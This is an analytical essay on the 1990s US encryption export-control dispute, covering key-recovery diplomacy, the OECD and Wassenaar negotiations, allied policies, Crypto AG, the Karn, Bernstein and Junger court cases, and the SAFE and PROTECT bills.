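The U.S. State Department's *Transcript of a Signal From Washington to the US Embassies* (1996) contains Aaron's instructions, dated November 22, 1996. He was to promote strong encryption together with a worldwide key recovery system, and to win acceptance of the principle that governments needed timely access to encrypted material, including cross-border access to keys or readable text. He was also to keep in mind the national interest in a strong American presence in foreign encryption markets.

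The administration needed other governments' support because it could not make key recovery compulsory and had to rely on the market. Its officials admitted this to the British at about the same time, according to the US government's *Transcript of a US Presentation given at a US/UK Government Meeting*. They said companies would be more willing to build key-recovery products if many governments made clear that they wanted access. Under the plan, users would leave a copy of their key with a private agent in the United States or abroad, and governments would help one another obtain keys or readable text for investigations.

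Aaron's first report was encouraging. He had met officials from France, Britain, Germany, Belgium, Canada and the European Commission, and told the conference that all of them supported lawful access in principle. Many wanted stronger controls than America's. Almost all disliked the new American policy of allowing exports of 56-bit products without key recovery, and several objected that the United States had no domestic controls on encryption.

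Some governments were already changing their controls on encryption. As Denning describes, France had long required a license to use encryption, but now waived it for people who left their keys with approved key holders. Britain proposed to license companies that offered encryption services to the public and to make them hold their customers' keys. Japan had required an export license for encryption orders above 1 million yen, and it lowered that threshold to 50,000 yen, or about $450. Japanese officials attributed the change to the international mood and denied that the United States had pressed them.

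So the administration had some reason in early 1997 to hope for an international standard. But governments that supported lawful access did not necessarily support the American plan. France wanted the key holders to be French, which suggests that even a government that liked key recovery did not want American firms holding its citizens' keys. Aaron reported that many governments also suspected Washington of seeking a commercial advantage, and his own instructions made that suspicion reasonable.

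### The OECD guidelines

The United States had asked the OECD to write common guidelines on encryption and lobbied for them to include key escrow. GILC reports that France and Britain supported the American position, while Japan's trade ministry strongly opposed it. The Scandinavian governments thought escrow would undermine trust in encryption.

The result was the OECD's nonbinding *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy*, which members adopted on March 27, 1997. Under its sixth principle, national policies "may allow lawful access" to readable text or keys, but the accompanying explanation said this did not imply that governments should, or should not, pass laws allowing such access. Users could choose any method of encryption, "subject to applicable law", and governments were to avoid unjustified obstacles to trade.

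GILC, which opposed escrow, presents the guidelines as a rejection of American pressure. That goes further than the text, which allows key recovery and mentions key management systems as a possible way to balance the interests of users and the police. Aaron could also point out that when the negotiators asked the delegations whether any government wished to give up lawful access, none did. But the administration needed other governments to create demand for key recovery, and the guidelines didn't require them to do anything.

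Several then did so, or rejected key recovery outright. In October 1997 the European Commission warned that restricting encryption could prevent law-abiding companies from protecting themselves, and that escrow would not entirely stop criminals from using it. In December Belgium wrote the freedom to use encryption into law.

### The Wassenaar changes of December 1998

Aaron's clearest success came on December 3, 1998, when the 33 Wassenaar states, meeting in Vienna, revised their list of controlled encryption. Canada's Department of Foreign Affairs and International Trade's *Export Controls on Cryptographic Goods* (1998) explains the changes to exporters, and EFA's *Wassenaar Arrangement 1998*, compiled by Electronic Frontiers Australia, a civil liberties group, reproduces the main passages. For the secret-key ciphers at the center of the American dispute, the list changed as follows:

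| Kind of product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-market software, up to 64 bits | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Mass-market software, above 64 bits | Not controlled | Controlled |
| Mass-market hardware, up to 64 bits | Controlled | Not controlled |
| Other products, up to 56 bits | Controlled | Not controlled |
| Other products, above 56 bits | Controlled | Controlled |
| Public-domain software, any key length | Not controlled | Not controlled |

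Public-key systems had separate limits of 512 bits for RSA and the usual form of Diffie-Hellman, and 112 bits for elliptic-curve methods, which need shorter keys. The members also removed controls on products that only verified identities or signatures, equipment designed for banking, and encryption used to prevent copying of films and recordings. To qualify for the 64-bit limit, a mass-market product had to have encryption that users could not easily change, and its maker had to give its government technical details on request.

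The new limits released little strong encryption from control, since EFF had already broken a 56-bit key that July. A 64-bit key takes 256 times as much work to break, but a government could still plausibly do it. The new control on mass-market software above 64 bits mattered more, because it covered the common programs that worried the agencies most.

That control was also temporary and would lapse after two years unless every member agreed to renew it. Any one state could therefore end it, just as any one state could normally stop Wassenaar from adding a restriction. By June 2002 the limit was gone, and a rule in the Federal Register (2002) brought American regulations into line by extending mass-market treatment to products above 64 bits.

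The American and German governments both claimed victory. In the U.S. Commerce Department's *U.S. Applauds Agreement on Encryption in International Export Control* (1998), Aaron praised the deal for going a long way toward "leveling the playing field" for exporters. American companies had also wanted a level field, but Pressman (1998) reported for Reuters that they had asked for looser rules at home, not tighter ones abroad. Five days later, Germany's economics ministry announced that the controls had been relaxed. In its press release, translated in *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998), the ministry stressed that there would be no key recovery. The United States had sought favorable export terms for key-recovery products but did not get them.

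Some critics did not believe Aaron at first. The next day, John Gilmore, a founder of EFF, wrote in *So far, I think Mr. Aarons' Wassenaar statement is disinformation* (Gilmore, 1998) that he could find no confirmation that the members had changed the mass-market exemption. The published list proved Aaron right on this point. In the IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998), two of the internet's standards bodies deplored the changes for further limiting the availability of encryption.

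### Why the public-domain exemption mattered

The members had closed the exemption for software sold in shops but kept the one for public-domain software, which covered any software made available without restrictions on its further distribution, even if somebody held the copyright. To EFA, this seemed to protect at least the free version of PGP. The GNU Project, which writes free software, had prepared for new restrictions but concluded from the published text that the threat was probably a false alarm, although no lawyer had checked this interpretation.

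A programmer in Germany could therefore publish the source code of a 128-bit program worldwide without breaching the Wassenaar agreement, while an American still could not. The *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* explains that the Commerce Department exempted most publicly available software from its rules but specifically excluded encryption. After seeking common rules for two years, the United States held its own free-software programmers to stricter ones than the agreement required.

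The exemption covered free programs such as SSLeay and OpenSSL, which were the hardest part of the foreign supply to control anyway. In practice, it made the agreement nearly useless for keeping strong encryption from terrorists and foreign governments.

It did less for ordinary users, because a program sold in shops fell under the new 64-bit limit even if the encryption library built into it, such as OpenSSL, was free. The agreement could therefore still have kept encryption weak in common commercial products if its members had applied it strictly.

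Internet distribution was another weak point. GILC reports that the new controls did not apply to downloads and other intangible transfers. Austria and Belgium controlled only physical exports, but Canada encouraged exporters to treat a download like a diskette.

### Canada, France and Germany

Canada showed within three weeks how little the 64-bit limit might restrict exports. On December 23, 1998, its foreign ministry said it would carry out the Wassenaar changes in about six months and, as soon as practicable, issue a general permit for mass-market software with keys of up to 128 bits. Exporters would not need a separate permit for each sale. Canada would therefore add 128-bit programs to its control list, as it had agreed to do, but still let companies export them.

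This followed the policy the industry minister, John Manley, announced in October. Canadians could develop, import and use encryption of any strength, and the government would not require key recovery. Its main stated reason was commercial. It wanted Canadian firms to increase their sales and world market share, and hoped to make the country a leader in electronic commerce. It had also weighed privacy and human rights, and acknowledged that encryption would sometimes hamper the police.

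But Canada did enforce American controls on American products. It required a permit to re-export encryption of American origin, even mass-market and public-domain software that could have been exported freely if it were Canadian. This helps explain why the United States let encryption go to Canada without a license.

France changed its position most sharply. It had controlled encryption more tightly than the United States and had supported key escrow at the OECD, but in January 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that it would drop its escrow system and let people use encryption freely. He argued that the existing law restricted users heavily without giving the authorities much help against criminals, and that people needed encryption to protect their privacy against electronic spying. He also promised to strengthen the authorities' technical capacities. Because France had tried a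 stricter form of the policy that Washington was recommending to others, its reversal hurt Aaron's case more than opposition from a country that had never supported the policy.

Germany and the Scandinavian countries had led much of the opposition to the American proposals. In June 1999 the German cabinet adopted a policy statement promising not to restrict the availability of encryption in Germany, citing citizens' privacy, electronic commerce and the protection of business secrets. The cabinet also considered German manufacturers' ability to make secure products essential to the country's security. It wanted the ministries to report after two years on whether encryption was obstructing the police.

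Distrust of the United States made these arguments more persuasive. In January 1998 the European Parliament issued a report on large-scale monitoring of European communications by the NSA. A German company that left its keys with an American agent would have had to trust the U.S. government to obtain them only for proper investigations. Even an agent in Germany might have had to release keys under the sharing arrangements that Aaron was seeking.

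The German economics ministry also helped pay for GnuPG, a free program that could replace PGP. Its main author, Werner Koch, was German, and the money supported documentation and a Windows version. American officials had argued that few people would use foreign encryption because it was inconvenient, but an allied government was paying to make a strong foreign program easier to use. Germany was promoting strong encryption rather than matching the American controls, although the grant did not build encryption into word processors.

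Not every ally moved this far. Britain had joined the United States in seeking special terms for key recovery at Wassenaar. In early 1999 it was still working on legislation that might have pushed companies into holding keys, though support for this was fading. The European Commission proposed in May 1998 to replace licenses for encryption traded between member states with a notification, and the European Union freed nearly all of that trade in 2000.

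### Foreign controls and Crypto AG

American officials were right that foreign competitors also faced export controls on encryption. In 1997 the Commerce Department told Congress that every country producing encryption had such controls, and in 1998 the OECD counted them in 27 of its 29 members. But these counts do not measure how often governments refused licenses. Switzerland told GILC that it kept its permit process efficient so that Swiss firms could increase their sales worldwide. A customer choosing between a Swiss and an American supplier cared whether the product would arrive, so a permit that the Swiss firm could count on was little obstacle.

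A foreign product could also serve American intelligence without any public agreement. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to governments around the world. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it in 1970 and arranged for many of its machines to use encryption they could break. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, but the CIA owned the company throughout the dispute over export controls. The ownership became public only in 2020.

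This is a serious objection to treating foreign supply as independent. A government that bought Swiss machines to avoid American surveillance might have been buying from the CIA. Crypto AG's customers also resembled NSA's traditional targets much more than users of exported web browsers did. The BND's part in the company also matters for interpreting Germany's later policy. The German government objected to American key recovery, but German intelligence had spent two decades reading foreign messages with American help.

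Still, Crypto AG does not represent the whole foreign supply, and its equipment had little in common with the products that American software firms feared. Its government customers had to trust a supplier whose owners were secret, whereas anyone could read the source code of SSLeay or GnuPG. Mistakes in that code could also go unnoticed, but an intelligence agency that bought out the programmers would not have gained control over copies that other people already had.

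## Foreign availability in the courts

American exporters could also raise foreign supply in court. To win, they needed a law that made it relevant, but the executive order of November 1996, which moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, kept them from using the statutory test of foreign availability.

### What Executive Order 13026 removed

In the order *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), the president determined that exports of encryption could harm national security and foreign policy even where comparable products "are or appear to be available" from foreign sources. He also determined that disclosing the facts about foreign availability, or arguing about them in court, would expose classified information. He therefore suspended the statutory provisions on foreign availability, and the regulations implementing them, for encryption.

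The finding about harm made an exporter's best evidence irrelevant. After the order, officials could refuse a license even if the exporter proved to their satisfaction that a German firm sold the same product to anyone who asked.

Suspending the provisions also ended the government's duty to act on evidence of foreign availability. The Secretary of Commerce could consider foreign products "in his discretion" when deciding whether to grant a license or drop a control, as Clinton also told Congress in a letter. But the Secretary did not have to grant a license because of that evidence, so an exporter had little basis for challenging him in court for ignoring it.

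Clinton's secrecy finding gave the government a reason to keep the whole subject of foreign availability away from judges. The finding was partly justified. It covered both the existence of foreign products, which was no secret, and their quality, which was more sensitive. If an exporter claimed that a foreign program was as good as his own, the government might have had to reveal that the NSA could break the foreign one.

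Clinton also wrote that the government had to control encryption software because of its "functional capacity", not because of any information it conveyed. This reasoning kept encryption outside the exemptions that the Commerce Department gave to published information. It also gave government lawyers an answer to plaintiffs who were already arguing in court that their programs were speech.

The transfer did help challengers in one respect, because the bar on judicial review of the Munitions List no longer applied to commercial encryption. The lapsed 1979 export statute had a similar bar, but the emergency powers act that Clinton relied on had none. The government conceded this in *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, a brief it later filed against the engineer Philip Karn, but argued that judges should still leave such decisions alone.

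A constitutional claim was the safer way to challenge the controls in court, and FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) described it as about the only way an exporter had. Karn and the two other main challengers, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, all argued that the controls violated their freedom of speech. They wanted to distribute source code, the form of a program that people write and read, which other software converts into instructions a computer can run.

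### Karn and the diskette

Of the court cases, Karn's raised foreign availability most directly. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which includes printed source code for several ciphers. The department replied that it had no jurisdiction over the book. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified it as a munition. He lost two appeals within the department, the second in June 1995, and sued that September.

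Judge Charles Richey of the federal district court in Washington ruled against Karn on every point. Richey complained in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (Richey, 1996) that Karn was in court only because he had failed to persuade Congress and the executive branch.

Courts can normally overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary. Karn accepted that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the Munitions List itself, but argued that they could still decide whether his diskette belonged on it. Richey called this reading of the law "strained and unreasonable". He thought it would allow every exporter who received an unwelcome classification to sue.

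The free speech claim was harder to dismiss, because the bar on review did not apply to constitutional questions. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the code and its explanatory comments. Courts presume that a restriction is invalid if the government imposed it because it dislikes the ideas expressed. Richey found that the government restricted the code to stop foreign intelligence targets from encrypting their messages and did not care what ideas the code contained.

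He therefore applied the more lenient *O'Brien* test, named after a 1968 case about burning draft cards. Under this test, the restriction had to be within the government's constitutional power, further an important interest, and limit speech no more than was essential to that interest.

Foreign availability can matter under this test in two ways. A control that keeps encryption from nobody does not further the government's interest, however important that interest is. And if the control achieves nothing, any burden it places on speech is unnecessary. Karn made the second argument, saying the ciphers on his diskette were already widely available abroad or weak enough for the NSA to break. Richey thought this was an attack on the government's interest and rejected it.

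In Richey's view, the president had judged that the spread of encryption would harm the United States "despite the availability of cryptographic software through the Internet", and Karn was trying "to disguise a disagreement" with that judgment as a dispute about facts. Richey did not find that foreign supply was small. He wrote that the court would not look into the matter even if the dispute was factual.

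Richey added that Karn could not seriously deny that more encryption products would be available to foreign intelligence targets if the government lifted the controls. This is true, but it is weak evidence of harm, because a diskette of textbook ciphers would add one more product to a list that already included free programs on foreign servers. Karn wanted the court to examine whether the diskette would give anyone abroad an ability they lacked.

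Karn also argued that it was irrational to control the diskette but not the book. Richey rejected this argument because due process requires only a reasonable connection between a rule and its purpose, and Karn had conceded that the book took more time and effort to use.

### Karn's second attempt

Clinton moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department while Karn's appeal was pending. In January 1997 the D.C. Circuit sent the case, *Karn v. U.S. Department of State*, back to the district court to consider the new rules. The judges wrote that a court should look for other ways to resolve a case before it decides a constitutional question, so they did not rule on the free speech claim.

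Karn wanted the appeals court to order a hearing on factual questions, such as the international availability of the source code and whether exporting it would affect national security. The court left the district judge to decide whether to hold one.

Karn meanwhile had to ask the Commerce Department about the same diskette. The department ruled in August 1997 that he needed a license, and Under Secretary William Reinsch rejected his appeal in November. Karn had pointed out that the code was already on the internet. Reinsch did not have to dispute this, and instead repeated the president's finding that exports could do harm even where comparable products existed abroad.

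In its brief, the government then gave a legal and a practical reason why foreign supply should not matter. The legal reason was that a rule can be rational even if it covers some harmless cases. If Karn's code was already abroad, the rule might be broader than necessary for his diskette, but that did not make it unconstitutional. The government cited decisions under which it needed no evidence that its rule was rational, and a real dispute about the facts was itself a reason to rule in its favor. On this view, even extensive evidence about foreign products would not have helped Karn.

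The practical reason was that NSA already had to deal with foreign encryption every day, and its work would become harder if reliable American suppliers could send encryption products to anyone in any quantity. This argument is reasonable for Netscape's browser, which had millions of users, but much weaker for a diskette of textbook ciphers that still needed some programming before it could encrypt a message.

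The government also used Karn's own experiment against him. To show that the book was as good as the diskette, he had scanned the printed code for Triple DES and made it work. He had to correct errors at five points, some of them in the book. The government argued that most people would not go to this trouble, and many would not know how.

Only one person abroad had to scan the book and correct the code, because everyone else could copy the result. Volunteers did this for PGP's foreign users in 1997. By comparing the book and the diskette for a single user, the government made the book look like a greater obstacle than it was.

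Richey died in March 1997, and Judge Louis Oberdorfer took over *Karn v. United States Department of State* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In February 1999, five years after Karn's first application, Oberdorfer ordered a hearing on Karn's constitutional claims. In the order, he quoted Karn's request for evidence on international availability, but he limited the hearing to whether the diskette and the book differed materially as ways of producing a working encryption program. That excluded the question of whether people abroad already had the code.

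### Why judges deferred

Richey based his refusal on a long line of cases. He quoted a 1948 Supreme Court decision about airline routes, in which the Court described foreign policy decisions as involving "large elements of prophecy" and left them to elected officials. The government's brief also relied on *United States v. Martinez*, a 1990 appeals court decision about cryptographic devices on the Munitions List. The judges in that case found no manageable legal standard for deciding what belonged on the list, and noted that neither they nor the parties could see the intelligence reports behind the government's choice.

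Another case in the brief, from 1992, raised the problem of inconsistent rulings. The United States has several regional appeals courts, and one might allow an export that another prohibited. This would be especially awkward for an export control, because a product needs only one legal route out of the country.

These are good reasons for caution, but they apply much more to some facts than to others. A judge could easily find out whether a program was on a server in Italy, but could not easily learn how many of NSA's targets used it or what NSA would lose if more of them did. Both kinds of fact help determine whether a control is ineffective, and how much each matters depends on the control's purpose.

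The National Research Council thought the public could debate the policy without the secret evidence, which weakens the case for keeping foreign availability out of court. But the council was advising the government, and a judge might reasonably want to know more before overruling it, as Karn requested.

The deference also meant that the government never had to say in court how much intelligence the controls preserved. Richey accepted a sworn statement from William Crowell, NSA's deputy director, that the spread of encryption products would make it easier for foreign targets to hide information. Karn did not dispute that this was the government's motive. But Crowell's statement about the general danger of encryption did not answer Karn's question, which was how much one more copy would add to that danger.

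### Bernstein and the right to publish

Daniel Bernstein had more success, with an argument that did not depend on foreign supply. As a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, he invented an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper and in source code. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed permission to publish them. The department classified Snuffle as a munition, and it did not clarify that he could publish the paper until after he sued.

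Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech. On December 9 she held that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unconstitutional *prior restraint*, a rule requiring government permission before speaking. Clinton had already signed an order moving encryption licensing to the Commerce Department. Commerce issued its own rules three weeks after her ruling, and Bernstein had to challenge those as well.

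Bernstein first argued that the new rules exceeded the president's statutory powers. The emergency powers act did not allow the president to regulate exports of "information or informational materials" in any format, which he said included source code. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997) rejected the argument because the exemption excluded goods that the government controlled under certain sections of the 1979 export statute. The court also declined to review whether the president had exceeded his powers in making the transfer.

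The opinion mentions Clinton's finding on foreign supply when explaining why the usual exemption for publicly available software did not cover encryption. Patel held that the new rules were also an unconstitutional prior restraint, because they treated encryption software differently from other software under the same regulations. Clinton's order had required much of that special treatment, so it may have worked against the government. The system Patel struck down included the provisions that kept challengers from using the foreign availability test, though she ruled on other grounds.

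The government appealed. On May 6, 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, upheld her decision two to one. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Fletcher, 1999), the majority agreed that the rules were a prior restraint. Fletcher reasoned that they burdened scientific expression by requiring a license before publication, gave officials "boundless discretion", and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

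The panel objected to how the government controlled publication, and none of its grounds depended on how much encryption was available abroad. Bernstein could have won on the same grounds if Snuffle had been the only strong cipher in the world. The government might also have met the last two objections with clear standards, deadlines and prompt review by a judge, and then continued to require export licenses for software that anyone could download from Finland.

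Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, disagreed with treating source code mainly as expression. He argued that the basic function of encryption source code was to control computers, and that Bernstein was therefore not entitled to challenge the rules as a whole.

The majority's ruling concerned source code, but most American companies sold finished programs and kept their source code secret. Even if Bernstein's victory had lasted, it might have changed little directly for a company that wanted to sell a word processor with strong encryption in Frankfurt. It would have been more useful to programmers who wanted to work on OpenSSL with colleagues abroad.

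### Junger and the burden of proof

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department decided that four of them needed an export license. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the department also decided that he could export the first chapter of his textbook in print without a license, but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software.

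Judge James Gwin ruled against him in July 1998. According to AJR's *First Amendment Watch*, Gwin reasoned that people create encryption source code to do a specific task, not to communicate ideas, so the First Amendment did not protect it. He also held that the rules were permissible restrictions unrelated to the content of speech. To reach that conclusion, he had to accept that the rules served the government's interest, although strong encryption was by then sold in dozens of countries.

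On April 4, 2000, the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and some neighboring states, reversed his decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, 2000), it held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Code's ability to make a computer do something did not remove that protection, but it did affect how much regulation the Constitution allowed. The court used the same kind of intermediate test that Richey had applied to Karn.

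But Martin put more weight on the government's duty to justify its rule. Relying on a Supreme Court decision about cable television, he wrote that a government restricting speech must show that the harm is real and that the restriction will reduce it. National security could outweigh free speech, but the evidence so far did not settle whether it did in this case.

This gave the foreign availability argument a much better chance than it had in Karn's case. If the government had to prove that the rule would reduce the harm, Junger could reply that people abroad already had the same ciphers. The government would presumably have answered, as it did to Karn, that unlimited American exports would still make matters worse. A judge might have accepted this, but would have had a reason to ask how much worse.

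He never got the chance. The Commerce Department relaxed its rules for published source code in January, after the lawyers had argued the appeal. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back to Gwin without deciding whether the old or the new rules were constitutional.

### How the cases ended

Patel twice struck down the export controls on encryption, and the Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her, but neither court's decision permanently ended the controls. Her injunction concerned Bernstein's own ability to distribute encryption software, and the government had it stayed during the appeal. On September 30, 1999, less than five months after the panel's decision, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (Hug, 1999), the order for the rehearing, also withdrew the panel's opinion, which then no longer counted as precedent.

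The larger group never heard the case. The government added a broad exception to its rules, and the case went back to the district court. According to cr.yp.to, Bernstein's website, the government backed away from its remaining restrictions at a hearing in October 2002. The court then dismissed the case because there was no longer a concrete dispute to decide.

*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a law blog post, describes this as a deliberate strategy in which the government loosened its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down, and promised not to prosecute people whom the rules still covered. The sequence of events fits that account, although the government also had commercial and political reasons to loosen the rules.

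Junger settled after his case returned to the district court. In an account reposted in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, he explains that he did not want to risk his victory in the Sixth Circuit. That ruling established that source code is protected speech in the states the court covers, but it did not rule out requiring a license to export it.

Karn let his case end as moot after the January 2000 rules. On his website, *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000), he wrote that this was less satisfying than winning in court, but that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted." He also took comfort that two appeals courts had now held that the First Amendment protects source code, although one of those opinions had been withdrawn almost nine months before he wrote this in June 2000.

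## Foreign availability in Congress

Judge Richey thought Karn's dispute over the controls belonged in Congress. Members had been trying since 1993 to let American firms export encryption once foreigners were selling something similar, but none of their bills became law. The bills differed on what had to be available abroad, who would decide and how fast, and whether the president could still refuse.

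### From the Cantwell bill to SAFE

Representative Maria Cantwell and Senator Patty Murray introduced the first of these bills in the Congress of 1993–94. Representative Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, later used it as a model for his own. At the May 1997 hearing of the House Committee on International Relations, he said its principle was that if a foreign firm had a product, American firms should be able to offer the same one.

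The bill was meant to make foreign availability decisive, but the Clinton administration headed it off with a compromise, which Vice President Gore set out in a 1994 letter to Cantwell. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes the new policy of that July, under which the government would work with industry on a voluntary key escrow system for computer data, with private agents instead of government agencies holding the keys. Walker, who had lobbied for the bill, recalled that its opponents turned it into "a survey of worldwide cryptography". He was probably referring to the study that the Commerce Department and NSA finished in 1995, which did not oblige anyone to act.

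Members of Congress introduced two successor bills in 1996 and reintroduced them in 1997. Senator Conrad Burns of Montana sponsored the Promotion of Commerce On-Line in the Digital Era (Pro-CODE) Act, which would have eased export controls and banned mandatory key recovery. Under the 1997 version, a firm had to describe a product's encryption to the Commerce Department within 30 days after exporting it. The existing rules required the same information before export, as a condition of the license. The timing matters greatly for software because the government cannot recall a program once foreign customers have copied it.

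Goodlatte told the 1997 hearing that his bill, the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, did not abolish export controls. A firm would have to show that a foreign competitor had a comparable product, and could then export encryption of the same strength.

Representative Steve Rothman did not understand why the administration opposed this. When William Reinsch of the Commerce Department replied that he and Goodlatte disagreed about how far the technology had spread, Rothman pointed out that exporters would have to prove availability first. If Reinsch was right and comparable foreign products were scarce, few exporters could have met that test and the bill would have changed little. The administration's opposition makes more sense if it did not want foreign availability to decide whether a product could be exported, even when an exporter could prove it.

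### What members saw in 1997

John Gage, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, showed the subcommittee web pages in Finland and Croatia that offered source code for DES and other ciphers. He said a member could legally download the code with one click but would break the law by clicking again to send it back. Walker said he had given much the same demonstration, using DES from Finland, three and a half years earlier.

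Gage showed that anyone with a modem could get the code, but not that people abroad were using it. Most members who supported SAFE did not think this gap mattered. Representative Sam Gejdenson reasoned from earlier export disputes. He recalled two cabinet secretaries fighting over whether to allow exports of computers with 286 chips when shops in Beijing already sold the faster 386. In the dispute over telephone switches for China, he said, Israeli firms sold faster ones and the Chinese then learned to make their own. He thought encryption would be even harder to control, because creating a cipher required only a decent mathematician with a laptop, not the special factories needed to make fast computers.

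Gejdenson also relied on a newspaper story about the German firm Brokat. NSA's William Crowell answered that Brokat sold only home-banking products, and Robert Litt of the Justice Department joked that these would suit a terrorist who wanted to bank from home. Their objection was fair and mattered for the bill, because an American maker of email software could hardly call a banking product comparable. But when Gejdenson asked about other foreign suppliers, Crowell conceded that there were products on the market.

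Members also heard from the security agencies in closed briefings, so the public hearings contain only part of the evidence that influenced them. The National Research Council had thought the debate did not need secret evidence, but critics could not rebut the agencies' warnings because members could not repeat them.

### The rival bill

The administration generally favored the Secure Public Networks Act, which Senator John McCain and others introduced in 1997. The bill would have made key recovery the main condition for export. Firms could have exported encryption of any strength with an approved key-recovery system, and 56-bit products without one if they met certain requirements.

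The Senate Commerce Committee gave foreign availability a possible role in export decisions by adding an advisory board to the bill. Eight industry members and four officials, from the CIA, the FBI, NSA and the White House, would recommend whether to exempt stronger products that lacked key recovery. The board could only make recommendations, and the president could waive parts of the bill for national security or public safety. The committee voted to send the bill to the full Senate but never filed its report.

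Even this bill was too permissive for FBI director Louis Freeh, who objected in July 1997 that it would let strong encryption spread within the United States without key recovery. In September he asked Congress to require key recovery in encryption products, including imports. An import rule would have covered foreign products sold in the United States, which export controls did not reach, but not those sold abroad. Gore said Freeh was giving the FBI's view and that the administration's policy had not changed.

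The House Intelligence Committee nevertheless adopted an amendment in line with Freeh's position. Five committees considered SAFE that year. The Intelligence and National Security committees reversed some of the bill's main provisions and kept or tightened the export controls. The House Rules Committee, which decides how bills reach the floor, took no action on it.

Senator John Ashcroft of Missouri offered a third approach in the same Congress, the E-PRIVACY bill, which would have set up a board to determine whether comparable foreign products were commercially available. Like the others, it failed. The only bill on the subject to pass the House dealt with government computer security. An early version would have told the government's standards institute to develop tests for the strength of foreign encryption products, but the House removed that section before it voted. Congress thus gave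 up a possible source of public evidence on the quality of foreign products, which neither the industry's surveys nor NSA's secret tests had supplied.

### Five versions of SAFE in 1999

Goodlatte reintroduced SAFE on February 25, 1999, with 204 cosponsors. The bill eventually had 258, a majority of the 435 House members.

Goodlatte's bill relied on foreign availability less than his speeches suggested. His testimony in the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002) explains that generally available American products could be exported after a single 15-day review, whether or not any foreign firm sold something similar. The review was only to confirm that the product worked as its maker claimed. Foreign supply mattered mainly for other products, such as custom-designed systems. The bill required the Secretary of Commerce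 to allow their export for nonmilitary use if he found comparable encryption on sale from a foreign supplier "without effective restrictions", in the Congressional Research Service's summary. Those words most naturally mean that a foreign licensing rule would have defeated an American firm's claim only if the rule actually kept customers from buying the product.

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote and did not change its export provisions. Four other committees then rewrote the bill. The table compares the bill and the four committees' versions with the PROTECT Act, a Senate bill of the same year.

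| Version | Role of foreign availability | Who decided | Time allowed | Remaining power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE as introduced | A ground for export | Secretary of Commerce | 15-day review | Terrorist states, embargoes, and particular buyers on "substantial evidence" |
| SAFE, Commerce Committee | A ground for export | Commerce Department | 30 working days | The same, plus harm to national security and some crimes |
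| SAFE, International Relations | A ground for export | Secretary of Commerce | 30 working days | More grounds, on "credible" evidence |
| SAFE, Armed Services | A subject for advice | President | 180 days to set the first strength limit | Any export contrary to national security |
| SAFE, Intelligence | A subject for advice | President | Up to 45 days for review | Any export contrary to national security |
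| PROTECT Act | A ground for export above 64 bits | Advisory board and Secretary of Commerce | Up to 60 days for availability; 15 working days for review | Presidential override for national security |

Under the Commerce Committee's change, an official could have refused exports that the bill was supposed to allow by citing "harm to national security," the reason the government already gave for refusing licenses.

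The Armed Services and Intelligence committees discarded the principle. Under their proposals, the president alone would control exports, and courts could not review his decisions on national security. Armed Services would let him choose how strong a product could be before it needed a license, while Intelligence set the limit at 64 bits. Both committees would create a board to tell him about foreign products. Armed Services would also require the Commerce Department to survey foreign market shares at least every six months.

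That survey would have come closer to measuring foreign use than the industry's product counts had. But the president could have ignored the result, so Goodlatte's bill ended in much the same way as Cantwell's.

### The PROTECT Act and a German email program

McCain introduced the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade (PROTECT) Act on April 14, 1999, with Burns and others. He had sponsored the administration's preferred bill two years earlier, but the administration opposed this one. Burns told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would allow immediate export of strong encryption whenever foreign products of the same strength were generally available.

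In practice the export would not have been quite immediate. Suppose that the bill had become law by July 1, 1999, and that an American firm wanted to sell a 128-bit email program without key recovery to a small private company in Brazil. A German firm already sold a 128-bit email program to anyone who wanted it. The American firm's request would have gone roughly as follows:

1. The bill freed encryption only up to 64 bits, so the 128-bit program needed another route. A listed company would have qualified as a buyer under a license exception, as would a government in NATO, the OECD or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. For those customers the German program would not have mattered. I assume that the Brazilian firm fits none of the favored categories.
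2. The American firm would ask the new Encryption Export Advisory Board to find that such programs were generally or publicly available, or that a comparable one soon would be abroad. It would cite the German program.
3. If the board agreed, the Secretary of Commerce would have to approve or reject its finding. Ashcroft told the committee that this process could take up to 60 days, or until August 30.
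4. The program also needed a technical review, with a limit of 15 working days. If the government missed the deadline, the program would qualify automatically. If the review started only after the Secretary's decision, it would add about three weeks.
5. If the Secretary rejected the board's finding, a court could review his decision. The president could still block the export on national security grounds, and no court could review that.

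The American firm could therefore expect an answer in two to three months. From January 1, 2002, it could have avoided the board by using the Advanced Encryption Standard, the planned successor to DES, or an equivalent cipher.

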